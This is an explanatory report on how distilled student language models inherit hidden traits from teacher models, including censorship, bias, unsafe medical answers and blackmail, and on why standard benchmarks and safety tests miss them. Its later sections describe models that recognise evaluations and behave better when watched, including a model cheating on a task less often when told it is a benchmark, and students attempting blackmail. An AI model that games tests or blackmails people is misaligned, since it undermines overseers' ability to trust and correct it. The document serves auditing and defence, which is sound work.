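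The student may also come to identify as the teacher and then behave the way its own pretraining text described that model. For example, a student that identified as Gemma might express distress because it had been trained on online posts about Gemma doing so. Conmy tested this by deleting every answer that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names. A student trained on the remaining answers no longer identified as Gemma but was just as negative. The DeepMind team also doubts that its students acquired a single "Gemini" character, because the three traits responded so differently to the same changes.

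Two explanations remain for why deleting the worst examples fails, and they are hard to tell apart. The student may generalise from examples too mild for a filter to catch, or it may acquire a broad character that fits the teacher's answers as a whole and happens to include the trait.

Deletion does work on some flaws. In *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026), the teacher's explanations contained phrases that revealed its access to the correct diagnosis. A student trained on these explanations reproduced the pattern even though it had no such access. A second student, trained after the researchers removed the phrases, did not. On 2,000 cases covering 250 diseases, the second student was significantly more accurate than the teacher, but the first was not. A filter could find nearly all instances of the flaw because the wording was recognisable.

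Blocking one known carrier of a less explicit trait can reverse the trait's effect on students. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) describes an experiment that held constant the number values carrying a teacher's animal preference. The students still differed according to their teacher, but those whose teacher preferred ravens to snails became more likely to name snails. This happened in all five comparisons for that pair of animals, while another pair showed little or no effect. A tester looking only for a preference for ravens would have missed the change.

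Developers can also alter the training itself. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, found that paraphrasing the data was an unreliable defence. Penalising the student for departing from the base model's output probabilities worked better. They kept the penalty strong during the first pass through the data, then reduced it to zero. When students trained on reasoning about maths problems, ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of naming the teacher's preferred animal by an average of 3.3 percentage points, compared with 0.9 with the penalty. The penalty reduced the average gain in maths accuracy only slightly, from 23.0 points to 22.2, although Llama 3 8B's gain fell by more than 7 points. Applying the penalty late in training worked less well. Nearly all of these students shared their teacher's base model, so the method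 may be less effective against transfer between families.

### Predicting a trait from the data

Finding a problem before training would take fewer resources than repairing the student afterwards. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, propose a test that needs only the training data and the student model before it is trained on that data. They run each example through the model, record its activations at the last token, and average these over the dataset to get a vector h for each layer. They then ask the model test questions, such as who its favourite leader is, while adding αh to its activations, where α sets the strength. If the model names Ronald Reagan more often than usual, the method predicts that training on the data will have the same effect.

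The researchers tried this on four datasets that people and language models had screened for visible connections to the target. The table shows how often, in per cent, Qwen3-14B named the target.

| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

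Keyword searches and a GPT-4o judge detected nothing in any of these datasets, so even a rough prediction is an advance. The prediction took about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning. But a bank that read the Reagan prediction as a modest slant would have deployed a model that named him almost every time. The New York prediction was in the wrong direction, as the model named New York less often after fine-tuning. Training on ordinary data also reduced the rate to 0.8%, so fine-tuning in general probably caused the fall, and the method did not predict this effect.

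The published accuracy is also optimistic. Wang and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, but a tester would find it hard to choose the best value before knowing the outcome. In a separate test of unsafe answers, subtracting one dataset's vector raised the predicted rate from 40.75% to 48.0%, while adding it raised the rate to 47.25%. This suggests that the method was partly measuring how the model reacts to any disturbance. Every example in the biased datasets came from a biased source, and the researchers expect a mixture of clean and biased data to be harder. The tester must also know which trait to ask about.

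Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer a theory of how harmless-looking examples add up. Let s be a system prompt describing a behaviour, p an ordinary prompt and r its answer. Each example gets the score

log P(r | s, p) − log P(r | p),

which is positive if the model is more likely to write the answer when it has been told to behave in that way. Suppose a dataset has 20,000 answers, each 1% more likely under an instruction to favour a bank's own funds. Each scores about 0.01, far too little for a reviewer to notice, but together they score about 200.

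*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Syla and Li, 2026), notes on a lecture by one of the theory's authors, explains why the total of the scores matters. The derivation assumes that log P(r | s, p) is approximately the dot product of two vectors, φ(s) for the system prompt and ψ(p, r) for the example. An example's score is then the dot product of ψ(p, r) with φ(s) − φ(∅), where ∅ means no system prompt. This difference is the direction in which the instruction moves the model. Fine-tuning moves the model roughly towards the sum of all the ψ vectors, so if the scores have a positive total, the model moves partly in the direction of the instruction and starts to behave as though it had received it. The theory also assumes that ψ is similar in different models, which would explain transfer between families.

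Aden-Ali and colleagues tested the theory on existing datasets of paired better and worse answers. For each pair, they subtracted the worse answer's score from the better one's. They then trained students on the pairs with the largest differences, after removing any directly related to the target behaviour. Students trained only on English text began replying in another language, and others adopted an evil persona. The same selected data had these effects on models with different architectures. Selection alone was enough to produce the behaviours, since no teacher had written the data for that purpose. A vendor that uses one model to pick the best examples from a public dataset might therefore pass on some of that model's traits without training on anything the model wrote.

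An auditor could check a dataset for a particular behaviour by averaging the same score over many examples, as in Liu and colleagues' tests, and ideally comparing the average with that of a clean dataset. The auditor would still need to suspect that behaviour beforehand.

Hu and colleagues removed that requirement with a method called SALVE. In theory, if a system prompt gave the teacher its trait, that prompt makes the teacher's data more probable than any other prompt would. SALVE searches for this prompt in two stages. It first adjusts 128 artificial token vectors, placed where the system prompt would go, to maximise the probability the model assigns to the data. It then asks the model to state its system prompt and builds up the reply sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best fit a sample of the data. From number lists written by teachers with a favourite animal, SALVE recovered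 a prompt naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. A method in which GPT-5.4-mini studied examples and proposed prompts never recovered the right animal. SALVE also described the hidden trait in real preference data that another model had selected for flattery or misalignment.

This is the most promising check for a deployer that holds the data and the weights of a suitable model. However, most tests of it have used traits that came from a system prompt, while a teacher such as R1 acquired its traits in training. A positive result also does not prove that the student will misbehave, because SALVE found traits in some datasets that had not passed them on.

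### What a data check can certify

A bank or hospital can check the training data, or have its vendor do so, for explicit faults such as patient names, wrong answers, forbidden phrases and reasoning that reveals a diagnosis the model should not have had access to. The check can establish that these faults are absent or rare, and which model wrote each answer. The record of which model wrote each answer may be more useful than the content check, because students in the DeepMind experiments tended to behave like their teachers even when the prompts were identical.

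No content check so far can certify that a student lacks a trait its teacher has. Conmy's classifier found almost nothing wrong with the data that made his student deny facts about China. Auditors also learn little from reading the text when a student is distilled from output probabilities. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) studied teachers that refused to answer whenever a hidden trigger appeared. Students trained on the teachers' text inherited little of this behaviour, but students trained on the teachers' output probabilities could inherit much more.

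A distiller with the budget can learn more by also training a control student, provided that both students still have the same questions after filtering. *Imprinting* (2026) meets this condition by using science and technical questions and keeping only those that every version of the teacher answered correctly at least once. Each student then trains on correct answers to the same questions, and the data contain no harmful requests or refusals.

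If a bank discovers that its teacher model favours certain investment funds, it should ask the vendor to keep the questions about funds but replace the answers with ones from the bank's staff or from a teacher the bank has tested for the same slant. The bank would still need to test the student, because the new teacher may have other slants, and the answers that pass on the favouritism may be about another subject, as they were with role-play and blackmail.

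## What has been measured in financial and medical students

Only two published experiments appear to have compared a financial or medical student model with both its teacher and its base model, one in each field. Neither tested a model that a bank or hospital was using.

Other work in these fields answers only part of the question. The developers of FinRAG-12B compared it with its base model, and Wang compared the home-care agent with its teacher, but neither did both. Tuan (2026) tested a locally adapted Qwen3.6-27B student against GPT-5 on 40 Vietnamese financial tasks, and each model used at least one of the expected terms in 36 of them. That test measured skill and could not reveal an inherited slant. *Towards a more efficient bias detection in financial language models* (2026) measures bias by altering sentences from real financial statements and recording how the predictions of five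 models shift, but it compares the models with one another, not with any teacher. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) notes that distillation can change a model's social biases without affecting its performance scores, so good task results cannot replace a comparison with the teacher.

### A financial student of a censored teacher

The finance experiment comes from CTGT, a San Francisco company that sells distilled models. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) used DeepSeek V4 Flash to improve the financial reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They then tested whether the student had also picked up DeepSeek's censorship of subjects that are sensitive in China.

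DeepSeek contributed very little text. Penligent's *AI Model Distillation Safety*, a security vendor's account of the experiment, explains that when the student got a finance problem wrong, the researchers located the first faulty step and had DeepSeek write a short hint there. The student continued its own solution from the hint, and training covered about the next 100 tokens. Another copy of GPT-OSS-120B was trained the same way on hints it had written itself. The problems covered topics such as option pricing and discounted cash flow, and the training data contained nothing on subjects sensitive in China.

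The test set, LineageEval, has 152 matched pairs, each with a question about China and a similar one about somewhere else. Half are political, such as Tiananmen and the killings in Gwangju, South Korea. The rest concern economic events with political weight, such as the freeze on deposits at village banks in Henan and the Cyprus bail-in. A model that handles all difficult subjects badly will do badly on both questions in a pair, whereas a censored model will do worse on the question about China.

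Four language models, from xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, judged each answer from 0 to 100 on how fully it dealt with the facts. The censorship score is 100 minus the average of their scores. Asked about the famine during China's Great Leap Forward, DeepSeek blamed bad weather and mismanagement and gave no death toll. The judges' scores of 35, 30, 40 and 8 give a censorship score of about 72. DeepSeek's answer on the Soviet famine in Ukraine named Stalin and gave a death toll, and its censorship score was about 19, 53 points lower. The student's answer on the Great Leap Forward had a censorship score of only 8. *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, a forum post by CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, reports that the judges' scores correlated at 0.948 with 96 scores from people.

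The table gives the average gaps. The last column follows from the other two if both halves of the test had about the same number of usable pairs.

| Model | Political pairs | All pairs | Finance-related pairs (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, the teacher | 45.45 | 32.02 | 18.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B before training | 0.43 | 3.94 | 7.5 |
| Student with its own hints | 0.26 | 3.70 | 7.1 |
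| Student with DeepSeek's hints | −1.39 | 2.58 | 6.6 |

The result on the political pairs is clear, because DeepSeek's gap was very large and its student was no more censored than the base model. The finance-related pairs matter more to a bank, but the test is less sensitive on them because the teacher's gap was only about 11 points larger than the base model's. A student that had inherited a fifth of that difference would have moved by about 2 points, which could easily go undetected with 76 pairs. GPT-OSS-120B also had a gap of about 7 points on these pairs before it received any of DeepSeek's hints, perhaps because it had learned more about Cyprus than about Henan. A bank that tested only the student might have mistaken this existing gap for inherited censorship.

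The student that wrote its own hints did as well on financial reasoning as the one given DeepSeek's hints, in every repetition of the training. The student using its own hints scored 83.61% on the FinanceReasoning benchmark with a limit of 8,000 tokens per answer. A bank that can get the same improvement without an outside teacher avoids one possible source of inherited traits.

CTGT has a commercial interest in both findings because they make distillation look safe and its own method look sufficient. It told Semafor, for *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, that the models it sells do not use Chinese models. It has published LineageEval's prompts, scoring rules and code, so others can repeat the test on their own models. CTGT's own result is harder to check because the company offers the 120-billion-parameter students only through a website that allows a few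 free queries. It released the weights of a 20-billion-parameter student trained on its own hints, but only 33 of the 76 political pairs produced valid scores for that model.

### Why the censorship did not transfer

Conmy's *Open distillation of hereditary traits* had the opposite result. A Llama student picked up its teacher's censorship from answers that hardly mentioned China. The two students differed in size, earlier training, the questions they trained on and how much the teacher wrote.

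Conmy's student had 3 billion parameters and had only been pretrained, whereas GPT-OSS-120B was a finished chat model with established ways of answering political questions. Some evidence suggests that these are hard to change. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* reports that chat training suppressed transfer to varying degrees, and that a Qwen model tuned to identify as Claude did not adopt Claude's positions on sensitive questions about China. But neither size nor chat training reliably prevents transfer, since Nemotron 3 Super, another chat model with about 120 billion parameters, picked up blackmail from Gemma's answers in Conmy's other experiment.

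The narrow subject matter is another possible reason. Several readers of Gorlla's post objected that finance problems could hardly teach a model to censor history. Gorlla replied that most companies distil for one narrow task, so this is the case worth measuring. He is right that this case is relevant, but narrow training data did not prevent transfer in *Imprinting*. The researchers made one version of Qwen3-32B more willing to accept risks to people and another less willing. They trained three smaller chat models, two from other families, on each version's correct answers to science and technical questions. The test required an agent to choose between pursuing its business objective and avoiding a stated risk of human harm.

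A Qwen2.5-7B student of the cautious teacher avoided the harm in 58.7% of scenarios, compared with 31.0% for a student of the risk-accepting teacher. For IBM's Granite-4.1-8B, the figures were 51.5% and 28.1%. With a Mistral model as the teacher, the effect was weaker and Granite hardly changed.

The teacher's contribution is therefore the most likely explanation. Conmy's student learned to reproduce 20,000 complete answers, and the students in *Imprinting* also trained on complete answers. CTGT's pipeline used 176 hint examples, in which the student wrote the text it trained on, and 181 completions for supervised fine-tuning.

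However, a teacher can pass on a trait without writing anything. In another experiment in *Imprinting*, the students answered 6,943 questions themselves and the teacher only scored their text. Granite avoided harm in 42.5% of scenarios after training with the cautious teacher and 33.4% after training with the risk-accepting one. But this method gives the student feedback based on the probabilities the teacher assigns to the student's text, which is much more information than an occasional hint.

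No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time. CTGT's result is good evidence about a vendor that uses a foreign model for brief corrections on a narrow task, but weak evidence about one that trains on that model's complete answers, which is the more usual form of distillation. Training GPT-OSS-120B on DeepSeek's full solutions to the same finance problems would be informative. Gorlla plans instead to try a Chinese base model such as Qwen with a Chinese teacher. That is also worth doing, but Conmy found that Qwen's base model was already censored, so it would be essential to compare the student with Qwen before distillation.

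### A medical student that became less safe

*Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (Jahan and Sun, 2025) tested whether a copy of a medical model would keep its safeguards. Jahan and Sun collected answers to 48,000 public medical questions from Meditron-7B, a medical language model. They used 25,000 of the answers to train a LoRA adapter for Meta's Llama 3 8B, at a cost of about $12. The questions were ordinary, and the training data contained no refusals.

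The three models then responded to 50 harmful prompts on subjects such as self-harm, drug misuse and fake treatments, and a safety classifier graded the responses. A repeat of the test used 5,000 prompts written by a language model.

| Model | Unsafe answers to 50 prompts | Unsafe answers to 5,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B, the teacher | 33 | 48.9% |
| Llama 3 8B before training | 23 | 47.7% |
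| Student | 43 | 65.3% |

Jahan and Sun conclude that medical skill passed to the student while safety did not. The safety finding needs a caveat, because Meditron, the teacher, had little safety to pass on. It gave unsafe answers to two-thirds of the 50 prompts, more than the untrained Llama model did, though the two models performed about equally on the larger set.

The grading is also open to doubt. By a separate measure, Meditron gave a substantive answer to only 7 of the 50 prompts, so at least 26 of its 33 "unsafe" answers were not substantive. Some may have been harmful anyway, but such a large overlap suggests that at least one of the two measures is unreliable.

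The evidence that skill transferred is even weaker. Jahan and Sun measured how similar the models' answers to ordinary medical questions were, not whether the answers were correct. Neither of their two similarity measures suggests that the student closely copied Meditron. On one, which compared meaning, the student scored 0.54 against its own base model and 0.42 against Meditron, while the untrained Llama model scored 0.50 against Meditron. On the other, the student was slightly closer to Meditron than the untrained model was, at 0.35 to 0.32.

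The published counts do not establish that the student inherited its unsafe answers from Meditron. They imply that the student answered unsafely on all 33 prompts where Meditron did, and on ten more. But it was also unsafe on 22 of the 23 prompts where the base Llama model had been, so it was probably just answering almost everything. The experiment did not include a control student trained on another source of medical answers, which would have helped to separate the teacher's influence from the effect of fine-tuning.

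There is good reason to suspect that fine-tuning itself makes students less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three chat models on about 28,000 responses by OpenAI's o1-mini to harmful prompts in ten languages. On a separate test, o1-mini gave unsafe answers to only 3.1% of prompts, but after training the rate rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma 2 2B and from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3 8B. A smaller rise in Llama 3 8B may have been chance.

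About a third of o1-mini's responses discussed a dangerous subject carefully instead of refusing. Removing such responses from the training data reduced the damage to the students' safety, and in some students reversed it. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a student is safe because its teacher was, or because the vendor trained it on safe answers. It needs to know how the base model behaved before distillation, whatever the cause of any decline.

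### Biases that grow in the student

A student can show a bias more often than its teacher. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) planted biases in teachers through their fine-tuning data, then distilled students from them. One bias was to recommend a fictional shop when summarising product reviews. When they confined the bias to a single task, 25 biased examples, or 0.25% of the data, were enough to make the teacher give biased answers 69.4% of the time. The student did so 76.9% of the time.

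In another version, the researchers let the bias spread. On tasks not used in the distillation, it appeared 6.0 to 29.2 times as often in the student as in the teacher. The bias could still be uncommon in the student, since a rise from 1% to 6% is sixfold. But with increases this large, a clean result for the teacher on a task is weak evidence about the student. If a teacher sometimes promoted one company's funds when summarising market news, a bank would also have to check the student's replies to complaints and mortgage questions.

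Zhang and colleagues suggest that amplification happens because a student overfits to the most common patterns in its teacher's answers. That would explain the increase from 69.4% to 76.9% better than it explains the spread to new tasks, where the bias was presumably rare in the teacher. The effect appeared whether students trained on the teacher's text or on its output probabilities. Because Chaudhari and colleagues planted the biases, their figures show that amplification can happen but not how often it happens to biases that arise by accident.

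*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on ordinary distilled models. It compares models that learned to reason from a stronger teacher with similar models trained only to follow instructions. The students include the smallest distilled R1, a relative of the models in Chinese hospitals. The table gives averages in per cent.

| Behaviour | Instruction-tuned models | Distilled reasoning models |
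|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped answers to neutral prompts | 4.91 | 10.50 |
| Stereotyped answers when a prompt encouraged bias without naming a group | 1.82 | 8.75 |
| Toxicity score on neutral prompts | 17.72 | 20.28 |
| Refusing to judge ordinary ethical questions | 0.52 | 32.00 |
| Declining questions about events after their training | 24.52 | 8.15 |
| Leaking personal data despite examples of refusal | 22.36 | 5.12 |

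Stereotyping roughly doubled on neutral prompts, while toxicity, which developers may be more likely to test for, rose only slightly. A hospital using such a model to summarise records or suggest diagnoses should therefore test directly for differences in its output between patient groups. The students were also more likely to answer questions about events not covered by their training data, which is a risk when drug guidance or interest rates have changed since training. Protection of personal data, however, improved substantially.

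These figures do not establish that the students inherited the stereotyping, because Kini and colleagues compared them with instruction-tuned models and not with their teachers. They also tested models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and doesn't require a teacher. Those models gave stereotyped answers to 14.40% of neutral prompts, more than the distilled models did. Training a model to reason may therefore increase stereotyping whether or not it has a teacher. The models they tested had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, whereas the hospitals that Lv and colleagues describe were running distilled versions with 32 or 70 billion. These hospitals could run the same prompts through the teacher, R1, which is open, to find out whether it stereotypes patients too.

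## Why standard evaluations miss inherited traits

The usual evidence that a language model is fit for use comes from accuracy benchmarks, which compare its answers with an answer key, and safety tests, which check for answers that break a policy. A student model can do well on both and still have an inherited trait.

### What an accuracy score leaves out

Many inherited traits affect questions that have several acceptable answers, but benchmark questions normally have only one. For example, a student that inherited a preference for one company's funds could recommend that company whenever a customer asks for a suggestion. Its benchmark score would be unaffected if it could still define a money-market fund and calculate its yield correctly. In Dang and colleagues' experiment, the student that inherited a habit of deletion scored within three points of the untrained model on MMLU.

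An average can also stay the same while the answers behind it change. *FinForesight* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that research and forecast financial results, tested the effect of rephrasing questions without changing their meaning or the available evidence. Across four combinations of model and software, 17% to 24% of the predictions changed materially. Trivial numerical changes, such as different decimal precision, altered 7% to 9%. Yet the average score over both kinds of change moved by less than 0.003. The researchers take this as a sign that the systems understood the task, but a customer's forecast can still depend on how they worded the question. Similarly, a credit model that became stricter with one group of applicants and more lenient with another could keep the same overall accuracy.

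Accuracy on answerable questions also doesn't show what a model does when a question has no answer. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports that every model tested performed poorly on questions with an impossible premise, calculating an answer instead of pointing out the problem. A student model could learn this habit from its teacher without scoring any lower on a standard test of answerable questions.

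### Clean questions and realistic ones

Benchmark questions are also tidier than what patients or customers write. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) measured how much this matters by giving seven models 240 invented clinical cases, 40 for each of six tests. Each case had a tidy version and a more realistic one that added irrelevant detail, a contradiction or strong emotion, used everyday language, jumbled the order of events, or changed the patient's background.

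Two of the tests required a judgement that could be marked right or wrong. In the urgency test, the model had to pick the most urgent complaint. One tidy case lists chest pain, a scraped knee and hair loss. In the realistic version, the patient talks mostly about going bald and mentions the chest pain in passing. In the contradiction test, a patient might deny drinking although blood tests point to alcohol-related liver damage. The table shows how many of the 40 tidy cases each model judged correctly, and how many of those it got wrong in the realistic version.

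| Model | Urgency: right when tidy | Urgency: then wrong | Contradiction: right when tidy | Contradiction: then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39 | 2 | 33 | 9 |
| DeepSeek | 39 | 2 | 34 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39 | 2 | 39 | 4 |
| Qwen3-Max | 39 | 2 | 40 | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B, compressed to 4 bits | 39 | 1 | 38 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38 | 8 | 33 | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B, medically fine-tuned | 34 | 10 | 28 | 14 |

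On the tidy urgency cases, the small Qwen3-8B did almost as well as GPT-5, getting 38 right to GPT-5's 39. When patients described the same problems in their own words, Qwen3-8B got 8 of its 38 wrong and GPT-5 got 2 of its 39 wrong. Comparing only totals would again have missed some of the changes, because GPT-5 went from right to wrong on nine contradiction cases and from wrong to right on five others, a net loss of four.

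The medically fine-tuned model is the closest to what a vendor might sell to a hospital, and it performed worst. Shen and colleagues write that its scores on clean cases did not predict this, but it already had the lowest score on both sets of those cases. They also report that in 13 of 40 pairs of patients with different backgrounds, it extracted noticeably different information for the two patients, compared with 6 pairs for Qwen3-8B. This is weak evidence of demographic bias, because the models may have been reacting to differences in the writing. In the published example, a 45-year-old male engineer has a one-line clinical note, while a 68-year-old female cleaner talks at length about her itchy feet before mentioning her chest. The cases also came from clinicians at a single institution, and another language model graded the answers, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

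*V-FiLLM* (Larsen, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable result in finance. The researchers used tables styled after the 10-Q, the quarterly report that US companies file, and had a program generate each question with its answer. On clean tables, Gemma-31B scored 98.4% and DeepSeek V4 Flash, the teacher in CTGT's experiment, scored 96.4%. When the researchers emptied, corrupted or swapped cells that the question did not depend on, scores fell to between 70% and 85%. Changing the units reduced scores to 3% for Gemma and 22% for DeepSeek, apparently because the models read the numbers without checking the unit labels. The 3% may be partly an artefact, since Gemma scored 26% when the researchers combined all the disturbances, which should have been harder.

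*perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for altering test questions, cites a finding by Romanou and colleagues that a single meaning-preserving change reversed the ranking of two models in 63% of cases. A bank that chooses between two student models by their scores on unaltered benchmarks may therefore pick the less reliable one.

None of these studies looked for inherited traits, but a trait may appear only with messier input. A student model that learned from its teacher to accept whatever a customer asserts could do well in an exam, where nobody asserts anything false, but badly in a contradiction test.

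### Harms that are not on the list

Safety tests check for harms that the developer has listed in advance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the model, mainly judges responses to challenging prompts by whether they break OpenAI's safety policies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 groups its standard tests under usage policy, user wellbeing, and bias and integrity, with results for subjects such as child safety, elections and political even-handedness. A model that inherits a preference for one company's funds, or for surgery over physiotherapy, might not break any of these rules.

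A censored answer can also pass such a test. DeepSeek's account of the Great Leap Forward famine left out the death toll but contained nothing harmful. OpenAI separately checks whether its models refuse harmless requests, which would catch a refusal to discuss the famine but probably not an evasive answer.

Both companies test more widely than this. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff and counted signs of misaligned behaviour. But a system card describes the developer's own model, so a student model that someone else trains on that model's answers needs its own tests.

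Grading can hide a problem even when a test's questions cover the right subject. *HIVMedQA* (Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to grade ten models' answers to questions about HIV care on a five-point scale. GPT-4o scored every model higher when it had no expert's answer for comparison, by 0.73 points on average. A grader from the teacher model's family might be even worse at spotting an inherited trait, because it could have the same trait.

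### Traits tied to a topic or a prompt

Some traits appear on only one subject. Suppose a bank tests its student with 2,000 varied questions, ten of them about a competitor's products, and the student is unfairly negative in five of those ten. Those five answers are 0.25% of the total, and the bank could easily dismiss them as ordinary mistakes. In CTGT's experiment, DeepSeek's censorship was much weaker on finance-related questions than on political ones, so a test limited to finance would have understated the teacher's censorship.

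Other traits depend on the form of the prompt, as the preference for wolves did in Nief and colleagues' experiment. A deployed assistant may add a long system prompt, retrieved documents and the customer's account history to each question, which standard benchmarks don't include. A trait could therefore appear in use but not in testing, or the reverse.

Large developers face the same difficulty with their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is harder to find, and more harmful, than the company expects.

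### Weak models that look safe

A small student model may avoid harmful behaviour in a complex test only because it cannot follow the scenario. Conmy's Llama 3.2 3B student, which seldom attempted blackmail but often wrote gibberish, may be an example. If 100 responses include 3 attempts at blackmail and 50 unusable answers, the rate among usable answers is 6%, not 3%. Even 6% may understate the student's tendency to blackmail if it only partly understood the situation.

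Refusals can mislead in the same way. In the HIV study, Llama 3.2 1B refused to answer 12% of the questions, saying it could not assist, give medical advice or offer a diagnosis. It was also the weakest model by almost every measure. A safety test that counted each refusal as a success would have given it credit for these unhelpful replies.

Shen and colleagues argue that their compressed Qwen model seemed stable only because it was too impaired to react to changes. It almost never changed its answers under pressure, but its score for extracting information fell by 60% when they added irrelevant detail. Their explanation is doubtful, because the model judged 37 of the 40 realistic contradiction cases correctly, compared with GPT-5's 29. The extraction score is also hard to interpret, since the published formula cannot produce values as high as those the study reports for several models.

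A model can appear safe because it is not capable enough to complete a harmful task. This concern applies particularly to distilled students because most are small. Testers can address it by reporting unusable answers separately from safe ones and by including harmless tasks of the same length and difficulty. If a student cannot complete the harmless tasks, passing the safety test does not show that it is safe.

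### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an early, very visible example. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the model told safety researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening."

Models released since then often show evaluation awareness, and not always in what they write. Anthropic's investigators examined the internal state of Claude Mythos 5.2 during an automated audit, and a second model judged whether awareness of the test had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it had in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra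 when the model was reasoning at length. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites OpenAI's own report that GPT-6 Astra's successor showed more signs of awareness. These percentages come from different methods, so they do not show which company's model is more aware.

It is much less clear how far this awareness changes behaviour. As cheema points out, Anthropic's system card gives almost no estimate of the size or direction of the effect. One small experiment suggests that it can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two Claude models on a task that offered an obvious way to cheat. Adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work is tentative, according to peralice, who chose this line because it seemed the most likely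 to have an effect.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that when reasoning models say they are being tested, this has little effect on what they do. But it also notes that one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

A small student is probably less affected than these models, because evaluation awareness appears to grow with size. But it may still have some evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all the models it examined distinguish internally between evaluation and deployment in at least some layers.

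A bank or hospital may face the greater risk when it tests a large, recent teacher model. If the teacher behaves well because it detects the test, the result is poor evidence about the answers it writes when a vendor uses it to generate training data. Questions drawn from real customer messages, with personal details removed and in the format of the deployed system, should be harder to detect as a test than a published benchmark.

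### The arithmetic of rare behaviour

A test can also miss a trait because the trait seldom appears. Let p be the probability that any one answer shows it. If the answers are independent, the chance that n answers in a row are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one case is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The table gives this chance for three rates and three sizes of test.

| How often the behaviour occurs | 500 answers | 5,000 answers | 50,000 answers |
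|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 39.4% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.9% | 39.3% | 99.3% |

A tester who finds no cases of a behaviour will want to know how common it could still be. The standard measure is a 95% upper bound, the rate p at which a test of n responses would have a 5% chance of finding no cases. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n log(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

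After 500 clean answers, the behaviour could still occur at a rate of 3/500, or 0.6%, which would mean 6,000 occurrences in a million conversations. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test is too small to show that. Each of Shen and colleagues' tests had 40 cases, so a perfect result would leave a possible rate of about 7%. Lowering the possible rate to 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 clean answers.

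Even these figures are optimistic for most real tests. Asking 50 questions ten times each does not give 500 independent trials, because repeating the questions will not reveal a trait that none of them touches on. If the grader notices only half of the cases, the bound doubles, to 1.2% for 500 answers. Shen and colleagues also ran their models at a temperature of zero, which makes a model choose its most probable token at each step. This makes results easier to repeat, but a behaviour with a 1% chance of appearing in ordinary use may never appear in the test.

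The bound also applies only to the kind of question tested. OpenAI added a similar caution to its GPT-6 Astra report a few days after publication, noting that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### When the tester suspects a trait

A trait is much easier to find once the tester knows what to look for. Suppose one conversation in a thousand concerns a competitor's funds, and the student model is unfairly negative in half of those. The overall rate is 0.05%, so a random sample of 500 conversations has only a 22% chance of including a case. Asking ten questions about the competitor's funds has a 99.9% chance of producing one.

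Two published tests were small compared with general benchmarks, but both worked because the researchers had chosen a specific weakness to test. In one, GPT-5 and DeepSeek judged almost the same number of tidy contradiction cases correctly (33 and 34), but the 40 realistic versions showed that GPT-5 was much more likely to side with a mistaken patient. In the other, CTGT exposed DeepSeek's censorship with only 152 pairs of questions.

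A deployer that knows which model was the teacher can start by testing for behaviours others have already found in it. It can also prioritise decisions where a bias would do the most damage, such as lending or triage. But a targeted test covers only the trait it targets. A bank that thoroughly checked its student model for favouritism towards certain funds would not learn whether the model deletes dormant accounts.

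## Comparing student, teacher and base model on matched prompts

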